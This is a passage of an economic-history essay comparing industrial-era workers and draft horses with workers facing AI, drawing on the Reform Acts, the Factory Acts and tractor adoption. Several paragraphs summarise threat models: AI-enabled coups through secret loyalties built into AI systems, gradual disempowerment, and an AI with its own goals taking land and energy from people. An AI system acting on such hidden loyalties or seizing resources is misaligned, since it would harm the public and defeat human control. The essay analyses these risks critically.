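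In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested the theory on the Reform Act of 1832. Grey's bill passed its first big vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301 in March 1831. He then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results with those of earlier elections. On average, the share of a constituency's seats held by reformers rose from 43 per cent in 1830 to 57 per cent in 1831, and it rose more where there had been riots nearby.

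On Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of that swing. Some of their other methods, including one based on walking time from the Kent village where the riots began, give effects two to five times as large. At the top of that range, reformers would have lost a lot of ground without the riots, which is hard to believe, so the lower figures seem safer. As a check, Aidt and Franck found that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots took place.

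Supporters of reform had other motives besides fear. The Whigs had wanted a limited reform long before the Swing riots, partly on principle and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck's earlier study of the votes on the bill, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found that reform had some popular support. The House of Lords rejected the bill even after the election. Grey resigned in May 1832, riots broke out in industrial towns, and the Lords gave way only when the king promised to appoint enough new members to outvote them.

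The Act fits the model badly. It gave the vote to townspeople with property worth at least £10 a year and to some of the larger tenant farmers, which raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that in their model a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not reassure them, because the new voters have no reason to tax the rich on their behalf. More likely, Grey extended the vote to detach the middle class from the workers so that the two would not revolt together.

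The Chartists' defeat supports that reading. Chartism was the first mass political movement of British workers. Its charter of 1838 demanded votes for all men, secret ballots and four other reforms. Parliament rejected the huge petitions its supporters presented in 1839, 1842 and 1848. In 1848, when revolutions were overthrowing governments across Europe, tens of thousands of Londoners signed up as special constables to keep the Chartists in order. Many came from the middle class that had gained the vote under the 1832 Act.

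Working men got the vote in large numbers only in 1867. Lord John Russell had proposed extending it several times in the 1850s, but the Commons saw no need. The economy then slumped, new reform associations formed and, in July 1866, a riot broke out in Hyde Park. The 1867 Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and made workers the majority in the towns. Another Act in 1884 doubled the electorate.

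Some historians credit party rivalry instead. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed the 1867 Act after helping to defeat a milder Liberal bill, and he may have hoped that grateful workers would vote for him. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that he lost the next election and could have foreseen it. His Act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 per cent in the countryside, where it was strong. They think both parties considered reform inevitable and competed over its terms. That seems right, but rivalry may still have mattered, since a government under pressure from protesters can delay for years if its opponents are also content to wait.

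Evidence for the threat theory also comes from outside Britain. Sweden's Conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918, after revolution broke out in Russia and Germany. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports similar patterns elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. The theory explains votes for women less well. British women won the vote on equal terms with men only in 1928, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mostly to changed social values.

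### Pay came first, then hours, then schools

The dates of the main reforms make it possible to check whether they could have caused the rise in wages.

| Date | Change | What it mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1824–25 | Unions become legal, with most of their tactics still illegal | Bargaining |
| 1832 | Middle-class men get the vote | Political power |
| 1833 | Factory Act bars children under nine from most textile mills, limits older children's hours and creates inspectors | Hours, childhood |
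| 1844 | Factory Act limits women's hours and requires fences around dangerous machinery | Hours, safety |
| 1847 | Ten Hours Act covers women and teenagers in textile mills | Hours |
| 1867, 1884 | Most working men get the vote | Political power |
| 1870 | Education Act commits the state to schooling for all | Public services |
| 1871, 1875 | Unions gain legal protection and the right to picket peacefully | Bargaining |
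| 1891 | Elementary schooling becomes free | Public services |
| 1908–11 | Old-age pensions, minimum wages in a few trades, health and unemployment insurance | Security |

Allen's figures show that real wages were already rising before 1860, when hardly any workers could vote and they could be imprisoned for striking. So neither votes nor unions can have started the rise in pay. Wages grew faster after 1860, when workers had more power, but cheap American grain and heavier investment were also raising them by then. Probably fewer than one worker in ten belonged to a union in the 1880s.

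The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological change, goes further. Its paper *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* argues that competition between mill owners passed the gains on without help from politics. This explains why cloth got so cheap, but it is harder to reconcile with Crafts's finding that profits took a rising share of income. Falling prices also did not shorten the working day.

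Market forces probably account for most of the early rise in pay, but politics also affected what pay could buy. Aidt and Franck list the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 among the reforms that the 1832 Act made possible. The labourers who rioted in 1830 may therefore have helped to bring about cheaper bread sixteen years later, although the reformed Parliament had also expanded the use of workhouses for the poor.

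The case for law is much stronger on hours. A mill ran on one engine, so a spinner who preferred a ten-hour day could not go home while the machines kept turning. An owner who shortened the day alone raised his costs relative to his competitors'. A law that applied to every mill removed that disadvantage. Men worked alongside women and children, so limits on women's and children's hours often shortened the men's day too.

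Parliament passed the early Factory Acts before workers could vote, so their votes can't explain the Acts. Workers could still win reforms when landowners and manufacturers disagreed. Mill workers campaigned through local "short-time committees" and found allies among landowners and religious reformers such as Lord Ashley. Landed Conservatives had little to lose from regulating cotton mills, and many were angry with the manufacturers who had campaigned against the Corn Laws. The Ten Hours Act passed the year after the Corn Laws were repealed.

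Some reforms also suited employers. If later industry needed educated workers, as Galor and Moav think, owners of capital had a reason to support public schools. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) they showed that members of Parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902.

Workers' own interest in banning child labour also changed, as Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti explain in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005). Working children compete with unskilled adults and lower their pay, but a family that depends on its children's wages loses if the law bans child labour. As schooling became more valuable, more parents had smaller families and sent their children to school, which gave them good reason to want other people's children out of the mills.

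Still, schooling expanded soon after the vote did. In 1870, only 40 per cent of ten-year-olds were enrolled in school, and by 1900 all of them were. The politician Robert Lowe, who had opposed the second Reform Act of 1867, told the Commons that the country would now have to teach its future masters to read. Employers' needs might eventually have produced the same schools, but they had not done so in the previous century.

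Acemoglu and Robinson also point to taxes, which rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the vote, because Britain fought the First World War between those dates and was still paying for it in 1927. The pensions and insurance of 1908–11 are better evidence, since Parliament introduced them in peacetime, for voters most of whom would have been excluded fifty years earlier.

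Sewers are the clearest example of what higher pay could not buy, because a family that could afford more bread still could not drain its own street. In parts of early industrial Manchester, 33 privies served more than 7,000 people, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson cite.

Workers with little power did eventually earn more because employers needed them, so Acemoglu and Johnson's second condition seems too strong for pay. It seems about right for many other gains, such as shorter days, safer machines and schools, which workers would probably have waited far longer for without pressure on Parliament.

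### Strikes, armies and taxes

British workers had leverage because employers needed their labour and lost money during strikes. In 1889 the London dockers, who were among the poorest workers in the city, shut the port for about five weeks and won a wage of sixpence an hour. Handloom weavers had no such leverage by the 1830s, because if they had gone on strike, customers would have bought factory cloth instead.

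Governments needed workers too. They relied on soldiers to put down the Luddites, Peterloo and the Swing riots, and soldiers can refuse orders. German army units did refuse in 1918, and Germany's old elite accepted democracy within months. Governments also needed taxes from a productive population, especially in wartime. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after sending many who could not vote to fight in the trenches.

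Several writers fear that advanced AI would remove each of these sources of leverage. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they can't function without them. That pressure would weaken if AI systems did the work, staffed the offices and generated the revenue. This could happen without anyone seizing power, because each firm or ministry that replaces people with cheaper AI makes the public a little easier to ignore.

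Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI with oil. Rulers who get their income from oil often neglect schools and roads, because that income doesn't depend on educated, productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have the same weak incentive to invest in people.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, considers how someone might deliberately take power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups have failed because those people refused. A leader with loyal AI systems that could fight and administer would need far fewer people. The paper's particular concern is that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that a government later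 relies on.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if rich owners could guard AI-run factories with machines or switch them off remotely, a successful revolt might leave a poor family with £9 a year instead of £13. The family already has £10, so it wouldn't revolt, however well organized the poor were. The rich would then have no reason to offer money or votes.

But citizens of today's democracies already have the vote that the poor in the model were trying to get, and in the model a vote once granted is never taken away. Pensioners do not work, cannot usefully strike and would make poor soldiers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, at least partly because they vote. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the revenue widely instead of handing it to a ruling family.

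But both examples depend on other people. Workers pay the taxes that support pensioners, and expect to become pensioners themselves. Norway's officials and soldiers are Norwegians, most of whom would refuse to help abolish its parliament. No country has yet run a democracy in which hardly any voters are needed for anything.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that voting rights can't be withdrawn once granted, but their own historical evidence includes an exception. France introduced votes for all men after the revolution of 1848. In 1850 its legislature took the vote away from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 the elected president, Louis Napoleon, seized power with the army's help. He kept elections but controlled them. French workers therefore had effective use of the vote for only about two years. Most Western voters today have had it for generations, and live under courts and parties that developed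 around it. This makes a repeat much less likely while coups still require human accomplices, but it may offer less protection if AI removes that requirement.

The reply based on votes is therefore strongest now, while people still have the other kinds of leverage. They could use their votes to secure a claim on AI profits, or to spread control of powerful systems among several institutions, before they need to rely on either. The same goes for unions. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that AI can weaken workers' bargaining power even before it replaces them, by letting managers monitor them cheaply, minute by minute. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative expects workers to need political and bargaining power to get their share even if AI creates plenty of new tasks for them.

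### Labour law for AI

Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV described AI as part of another industrial revolution, with new threats to human dignity, justice and labour. He told the cardinals he had taken his name mainly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical, *Rerum Novarum*, dealt with the condition of workers in industrial society. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he insisted that workers were entitled to a living wage and to form their own associations.

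Rerum Novarum was influential, but it came late for Britain. By 1891 British unions had been fully legal for twenty years, and the first effective Factory Act was almost sixty years old. By contrast, Leo XIV spoke about AI less than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

Legislators have also started earlier this time, though on a small scale. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate against protected groups. California's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but the governor vetoed it.

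Like the early Factory Acts, the Illinois law regulates how employers treat workers. It may protect a job applicant from a biased program, much as the 1844 Act protected a mill girl from an unfenced shaft. It still lets an employer replace a whole department with AI, provided the employer does not discriminate in choosing whom to dismiss.

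## The draft horse in the United States, 1840–1960

Unlike British workers, who could strike, riot and eventually vote, draft horses had no such leverage, so their numbers depended almost entirely on what their work was worth to their owners. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made their work pulling ploughs, wagons, coaches and canal boats more valuable. After about 1920, tractors, cars and trucks took over that work, and within forty years the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by almost 90 percent.

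### Machines that made work for horses

Demand for horses held up despite predictions that canals or railways would soon make them useless. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, so some observers thought England would need far fewer horses once the canals were finished. But cheaper transport led people to send more goods, which kept horses in demand.

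The railway was a more direct rival. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one was left. But the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. As the historian Matthew Lowenstein of the Hoover Institution points out, railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased traffic so much that more horses were needed for the short trips to and from the stations.

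Haulage to and from stations can explain only a small part of the growth in the United States, because most American horses lived on farms. The 1900 census, reproduced in Roberts's *Number And Value Of Horses*, found only 13 per cent of horses elsewhere. The ploughing of new land by settlers in the West seems to have been a bigger cause. By the state counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 farm census, about two-thirds of the growth in farm horses and mules between 1840 and 1900 took place in states that lie mostly west of the Mississippi. In New England the number rose by only 44 per cent over the same period. Railways presumably contributed to the western growth too, because settlers could use them to send grain to distant cities.

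Farm machinery also needed horses. By 1900 they pulled planters, cultivators, mowers and reapers as well as ploughs. Steam power had little success in the fields. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, steam traction engines weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. In the 1890s manufacturers built fewer than 2,000 a year.

### How far the numbers fell

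Published figures for the rise and fall of the draft horse disagree, partly because some writers count only farm animals and others add those in cities. The table uses census counts of horses and mules on farms. The last column gives tractors' share of farm pulling power, as estimated in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Change since the row above | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
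|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | | |
| 1860 | 7.4 | +71% | |
| 1880 | 12.2 | +64% | |
| 1900 | 21.5 | +77% | |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +17% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% | 97% (1960) |

Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the US population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. According to the census, it grew fivefold in that period and did not approach sixfold growth until 1920.

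The census shows that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950. Horses alone fell by the same proportion, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *Horses* that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared in those twenty years, but a loss close to 90 per cent took about forty years, from 1920 to 1959. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the population 70 per cent below its peak by 1950, which matches the census.

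Horses in cities and mines did disappear roughly as fast as Jones describes, but earlier. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell 89 per cent in fifteen years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. City horses mostly pulled loads along streets, which motor vehicles could do quite early, but farm horses did many different jobs, and engineers had to build a machine that could do each of them.

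### One task at a time

The first petrol tractors, sold from 1902, weighed 20,000 pounds or more. They could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one still needed horses for the rest of the year. In 1915 a tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

Over the next 25 years manufacturers built tractors that could do the jobs farmers still kept horses for. Henry Ford's Fordson tractor, introduced in 1917, was small and cheap enough for ordinary farms. International Harvester's Farmall, from the mid-1920s, stood high enough off the ground to cultivate growing crops. The power take-off, a shaft turned by the engine, let a tractor power the machine it was towing. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors good at hauling, and within six years 95 per cent of new tractors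 had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

Many farms kept both draft animals and tractors for a long time. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had only a tractor. By 1954, 38 per cent had only a tractor.

Falling horse prices slowed the switch to tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915, and hay became cheaper too. A farmer comparing a tractor with a team of horses in the 1920s therefore found little difference in cost, which is why earlier historians thought the tractor had only a small advantage. Olmstead and Rhode argue that those comparisons were made while the horse market was collapsing, and that horses were still competitive because they had become so cheap.

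In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3 per cent of farms there had a tractor in 1925. Northern farms and cities were selling horses they no longer needed, and Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South. Wages could similarly fall in jobs that AI cannot do, if people who lose other jobs start competing for them.

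Breeders responded to the falling price of horses by raising fewer colts, before most farmers had bought a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt to the age of three. Breeders lose money when this ratio is below one. A lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to horses by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s the main breeding states typically had fewer than a third as many registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) as ten years earlier. The Department of Agriculture warned in 1931 that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to replace the animals that died.

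### Why comparative advantage did not save horses

Comparative advantage seems to imply that there is always something for the weaker party to do. This was true of horses, but it was not enough to protect them, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose a horse can plough 2 acres a day or haul 10 ton-miles (10 tons for one mile, or one ton for ten). A tractor can plough 10 acres or haul 100 ton-miles, so it is better at both. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both should have the horse plough 2 acres, which frees the tractor to haul another 20 ton-miles. The horse's work is worth as much as that extra hauling.

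Suppose a draft horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, and raising a colt to replace it adds 30 cents for each day the colt will work. As tractors and trucks multiply, the price of hauling falls.

| Price of hauling one ton-mile | Value of the horse's day | Left after upkeep | What the farmer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $2.00 | $0.50 | Keeps horses and breeds more |
| 8 cents | $1.60 | $0.10 | Keeps the horses he has and breeds no more |
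| 6 cents | $1.20 | −$0.30 | Stops keeping horses |

In the last row, ploughing an acre with the tractor costs 60 cents, the value of the hauling it could have done instead. The horse's 2 acres are therefore worth $1.20, less than the $1.50 it costs to keep the horse. The horse's comparative advantage in ploughing is the same in all three rows. Comparative advantage guarantees that its work is worth something, but the farmer needs that work to be worth more than the horse's upkeep.

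The same goes for people, because the principle doesn't stop wages from falling below the cost of food and rent. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) answers critics of his earlier claim that AI would not make human labour worthless. He reports that two of them agreed with the claim but thought the labour might be worth less than subsistence.

Machines also make a horse's upkeep cheaper. Suppose half of the horse's 1.50 dollars goes on feed and the price of feed halves. Upkeep drops to about 1.13 dollars, and the horse in the last row is worth keeping again. This probably kept many horses in work during the 1920s, since the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But the tractor did little to reduce the cost of a stable, a vet or the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year of looking after draft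 animals. A horse also has to be fed on days when it has no work, whereas an idle tractor burns no fuel. In the example, once hauling falls to 5 cents, the horse's day is worth a dollar, which is less than its upkeep even with the cheaper feed.

People could be luckier, because AI might cut the cost of many more things than feed, though rent may not be one of them.

### Leontief's comparison and Mokyr's answer

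Leontief, who won a Nobel Prize for tracing how industries use one another's products, was already comparing workers with horses in 1966. He returned to the comparison in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10 per cent and had been higher after each recession than after the one before. In 1983 he wrote that the role of people as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish" as the role of horses had.

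The trend he relied on stopped almost immediately. Unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 level since then, and the typical American's real wage did not fall as he had feared. Many economists now treat the comparison as one more failed prophecy. His timing was certainly wrong, but people in the 1830s also predicted the end of the horse, about ninety years before it happened. Forty years of healthy employment show that computers did not replace workers in general, but we can't infer from this whether a machine that does what computers could not will replace them.

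In a 2015 paper on the history of anxiety about technology, Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it "nonsensical" to suppose that robots would have an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. They expected comparative advantage to leave most workers with useful tasks. They are right that nobody can have a comparative advantage in everything, but the draft horse also had a comparative advantage in some work and was still replaced.

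The economist Brad DeLong made this objection within weeks, in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*. He wished the paper had discussed "peak horse", and showed that its reassurances could have been written about horses a century earlier: "Most horses will still have useful tasks to perform." He observed that the standard argument, that cheaper goods create new demand and re-employ the displaced, applies just as well to an animal working for its oats, apples and grooming.

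DeLong also explained why earlier machines had been good for people. A loom or a steam engine replaced muscles or fingers, but it was useless without control, which only a human brain could provide, so every new machine needed people. Horses were in a similar position while engines needed rails, because goods still had to be hauled to the station. If machines can provide that control, the reason past mechanization raised the value of human work disappears, or at least weakens.

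Mokyr and his co-authors did not promise that everyone would be well paid. They thought some workers might need their wages topped up through redistribution, and that governments might have to provide more housing, education and health care. DeLong asked what would happen to people without property if governments didn't do these things.

### Steady progress and sudden replacement

Jones, by contrast, argues that engines improved steadily for a very long time with little effect on horses, then suddenly replaced them once the engines were good enough. He expects the same pattern with AI and people.

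The reasoning is sound for a single task. Suppose ploughing an acre costs 75 cents with a horse and 3 dollars with a tractor, and the tractor's cost falls by 7 per cent a year. The horse is cheaper for nineteen years, so a farmer has no reason to change until the twentieth, when the tractor becomes cheaper. The tractor's cost fell no faster that year than before, but a farmer who had watched only how many of his neighbours used tractors would have been surprised.

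The number of draft animals on American farms fell by about a quarter in the 1920s, another quarter in the 1930s, and 45 per cent in the 1940s. The decline accelerated over forty years without a sudden collapse. It was gradual partly because farms differed in size and soil, tractors could not do every job, and falling horse prices kept changing the point at which it paid to switch. The Depression also slowed tractor sales in the 1930s, and during the Second World War the government limited how many tractors manufacturers could build.

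Jones has a stronger case if we look at new purchases instead of living horses. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power farmers added each year, except in the worst part of the Depression. Farms still had 22 million horses and mules in 1925, only 12 per cent fewer than in 1920, but most of the animals that would have replaced them were never bred. While the herd continued to plough most of the country's fields, its average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

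An economist in 1925 could have told from the number of colts that the horse trade was finished, even though the total number of horses was falling only slowly. The nearest equivalent to a colt in the labour market is a trainee, which is a reason to watch the hiring of beginners more closely than total employment. A gap in junior hiring need not be permanent, though, because horse breeding recovered a little in the mid-1930s when prices improved.

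Farmers also kept using horses for decades after they stopped replacing them, partly because they had already paid for them. An employer who can rent an AI system by the hour doesn't have to wait for existing equipment to wear out before switching. But workers, unlike horses, can sue for unfair dismissal, which could slow their replacement.

### People own things and vote

Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not expect people to fare as horses did. One of their reasons is that people can own capital. All the private wealth in a capitalist country belongs to people, directly or through pension funds, so the income from machines goes to somebody.

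Income from capital goes to rather few people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. If wages vanished, all income went to owners, and the poorer half received 5 per cent of it, each of them would get on average a tenth of the national average income. Output per head would have to grow tenfold for them to be as well off as the average person was before wages vanished. That is conceivable if AI is as productive as its makers hope, but the average for the poorer half includes many people who own nothing or are in debt.

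Ownership could be spread more widely. Since 1976 Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays each eligible resident a dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a similar "robot dividend". The Alaskan payment is far too small to live on, but the principle would work with a larger fund.

People, unlike horses, can vote, and Alaskans voted two to one to create the fund. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention a higher minimum wage as an example of voters' power, but it does little for someone whose work is worth 5 dollars an hour to an employer, because he will not hire her at 15. A dividend would help her more, because she would receive it whether or not anyone hired her. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also point out that people can revolt, but the history of the British franchise suggests reasons to doubt that votes and revolts would still work once governments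 no longer needed workers or soldiers.

These replies show that people might live well without wages, which depends on political choices that nobody has yet made. They do not show that wages will hold up.

### People are not horses at work either

Others reply that human work will keep its value. Tabarrok argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute, in his sense, has the same advantage at every task. If an engine is about 100 times better than a horse at everything, the horse has nothing to specialize in. AI may be worth a thousand people at one task and two at another, so people can move to the second. He compares AI and people to graduates and non-graduates, whom employers also treat as imperfect substitutes.

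The history of the draft horse counts against this argument. Engines became good substitutes for horses only after decades of work. A locomotive was far better than a horse at long journeys but useless in a field, and the tractors of 1920 could plough but not weed. Somebody applying Tabarrok's test then would have found very uneven advantages and concluded that horses were safe. Even the safe horse in his own example would still need to do work worth more than its upkeep. Uneven advantages create comparative advantage, and the hauling example had them in every row.

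Tabarrok's second point, that people can use new tools but horses "can't drive a tractor", is better. The tractor replaced both the horse and much of the labour of the person walking behind it, so we can compare what happened to the two. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had cut the work needed on American farms by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million people, more than a quarter of the decline in farm employment since 1910. According to White, many people who left farm work moved to cities and worked in factories and services, and millions of others found jobs off the farm without leaving the countryside. Leaving was painful for many families, but farmhands often ended up better paid elsewhere, whereas the tractor left horses with no useful work.

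Farmhands who lost their jobs to tractors found work that tractors couldn't do. People disagree about whether such work will exist after AI, so the farmhands' experience is not enough to settle the question. It does show that losing a trade is very different from losing one's value to every employer, which before AI had happened only to horses.

Tabarrok names two ways his argument could fail, though he considers both unlikely. Robots might become good at physical work while other technology stagnated, so they would replace people without making the world much richer. Or people might spend most of their income on something only AI could supply, such as status goods in a virtual world.

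### Where the saved dollar goes

Horses were not consumers, and the money that farmers and travellers saved on them went mostly to goods that horses could not supply. Tabarrok expects people who get richer from AI, by contrast, to spend the gains on things other people can make. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht 2026) develops this argument in the most detail, using Leontief's method of tracing a purchase back through every supplier. A cup of coffee, for example, contains the work of a barista, a roaster, a driver and a farmer. Demand for human labour reaches zero only if human work disappears from every stage of producing everything people buy.

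To show how hard this is, he supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and that people spend the other 15 per cent on services such as elder care, live performance and surgery, where human work makes up at least 30 per cent of the cost. Labour's share of income is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. He calls this a lower bound, but it depends on the two numbers he assumed. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent, output per worker would have to rise more than thirteenfold to keep the average wage the same.

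Zero is also the wrong test for the collapse of labour. By Albrecht's definition, which uses that test for human labour, American horse labour never collapsed, because nearly a third of farms still reported a horse or a mule in 1959.

His evidence about spending is stronger than his bound. As goods became cheaper in the twentieth century, Americans shifted their spending towards services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. He cites a study that attributes more than three-quarters of this kind of shift to people getting richer and wanting different things, rather than to price changes. He also notes that industries buying the most software pay workers 67 per cent of what they produce, against 55 per cent in those buying the least.

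But people bought more restaurant meals and health care in a century when machines could not cook, serve or nurse very well. The spending figures do not show how much they were paying for the service itself and how much for having a human provide it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make the same distinction with transport. Demand for travel grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did not help horses, because travellers mainly wanted to reach their destinations.

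The better evidence is about cases where people want a human rather than a machine. Brynjolfsson and McAfee list coaches, therapists, teachers and the staff of a favourite bar. Albrecht cites experiments by the economist Alex Imas, in which people valued a human-made picture 44 per cent more when others could not have it, and an AI-made one only 21 per cent more. He also presents Philip Trammell's counterargument that AI will keep inventing new products that compete for the same money. Original Coca-Cola once had half the American market for fizzy drinks. Its share fell below a fifth as new drinks appeared, even though plenty of people still liked it.

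Horses also offer a little evidence on how large a population a preference for the real thing can support. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* observes that the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require being a horse. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and related animals, nearly all kept for recreation. That was more than in 1960 and about a fifth of the number on and off farms in 1920. A preference for the real thing can therefore support a fair-sized population in comfort, but it supported far fewer animals than had once worked, even though Americans were by then much richer and could have afforded to keep many more.

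### Wages below upkeep

The horse is good evidence that a worker's market value can fall below the cost of keeping it alive and stay there, even after machines have raised that value for a century. Economists who call this impossible are wrong. It would happen to people only if machines could do nearly all human work cheaply, as tractors could do nearly all the work of horses, and no machine has yet done that.

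Lowenstein extends the comparison to human survival. At their height, in 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of American cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million. Americans were fond of horses, but farmers still used the rest of the land to grow food and fibre for people. Lowenstein argues that a very powerful AI with goals of its own would face the same incentive to use the land and energy that people live on, even if it bore them no ill will. He wants governments to consider slowing or stopping the development of such systems.

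His argument assumes that AI would come to own or control those resources, which is the claim most in need of proof. In the 1920s farmers already owned the land and the horses, and they, not the tractors, decided which animals to breed. The history of the horse shows how owners treat animals they no longer need, but it doesn't show how machines could become the owners.

A low wage does not reduce the number of people the way it reduced the number of horses. Children and pensioners mostly live on other people's income, and parents do not choose how many children to have by comparing a future wage with the price of food. Even the horses mostly died of old age. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000. Many farmers who had bought a tractor kept feeding the old team until it died.

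## Industrial power and European empire, 1839–1914

Farmers who replaced their horses already owned the land that fed the animals, but European empires used better machines to take land from other people. Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent by 1914, according to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* Both figures include Europe itself (8 per cent) and former colonies such as the United States.

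Industry grew over the same years. The table gives percentage shares of world manufacturing output from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. These figures match the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| of which United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| of which Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
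| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Bairoch thought that Asian output per head fell along with Asia's share, which can shrink even when output stays the same. His index, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Between 1750 and 1913, Britain rose from 10 to 115, while India fell from 7 to 2 and China from 8 to 3. Macmillan warns that the data are far from perfect.

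### A steamer on the Pearl River

In the 1830s British merchants paid for Chinese tea largely by smuggling opium from India into China. Chinese officials seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium in 1839, and Britain sent a fleet. The Royal Navy could beat any Chinese force at sea, but this gave Britain little leverage over an empire that fed its capital by river and canal. The navy's largest warships needed about 20 feet of water and a favourable wind, so they were of little use far inland.

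The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that John Laird's yard built for the East India Company in 1839, needed only 6 feet of water to float. It reached China late in 1840. At the mouth of the Pearl River one of its rockets blew up a war junk, and its captain then took it up shallow channels towards Canton. In 1842 British steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze, and troops captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal, the main grain route to Beijing, crosses the river. Within six weeks Chinese negotiators had signed the Treaty of Nanjing. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

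In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick generalized from cases like this one. He argued that the means of conquest mattered as much as motives such as greed and rivalry, which other historians had used to explain nineteenth-century empires. In his account, steamers, quinine, fast-loading guns and telegraphs made conquest cheap enough for Europeans to act on motives they already had.

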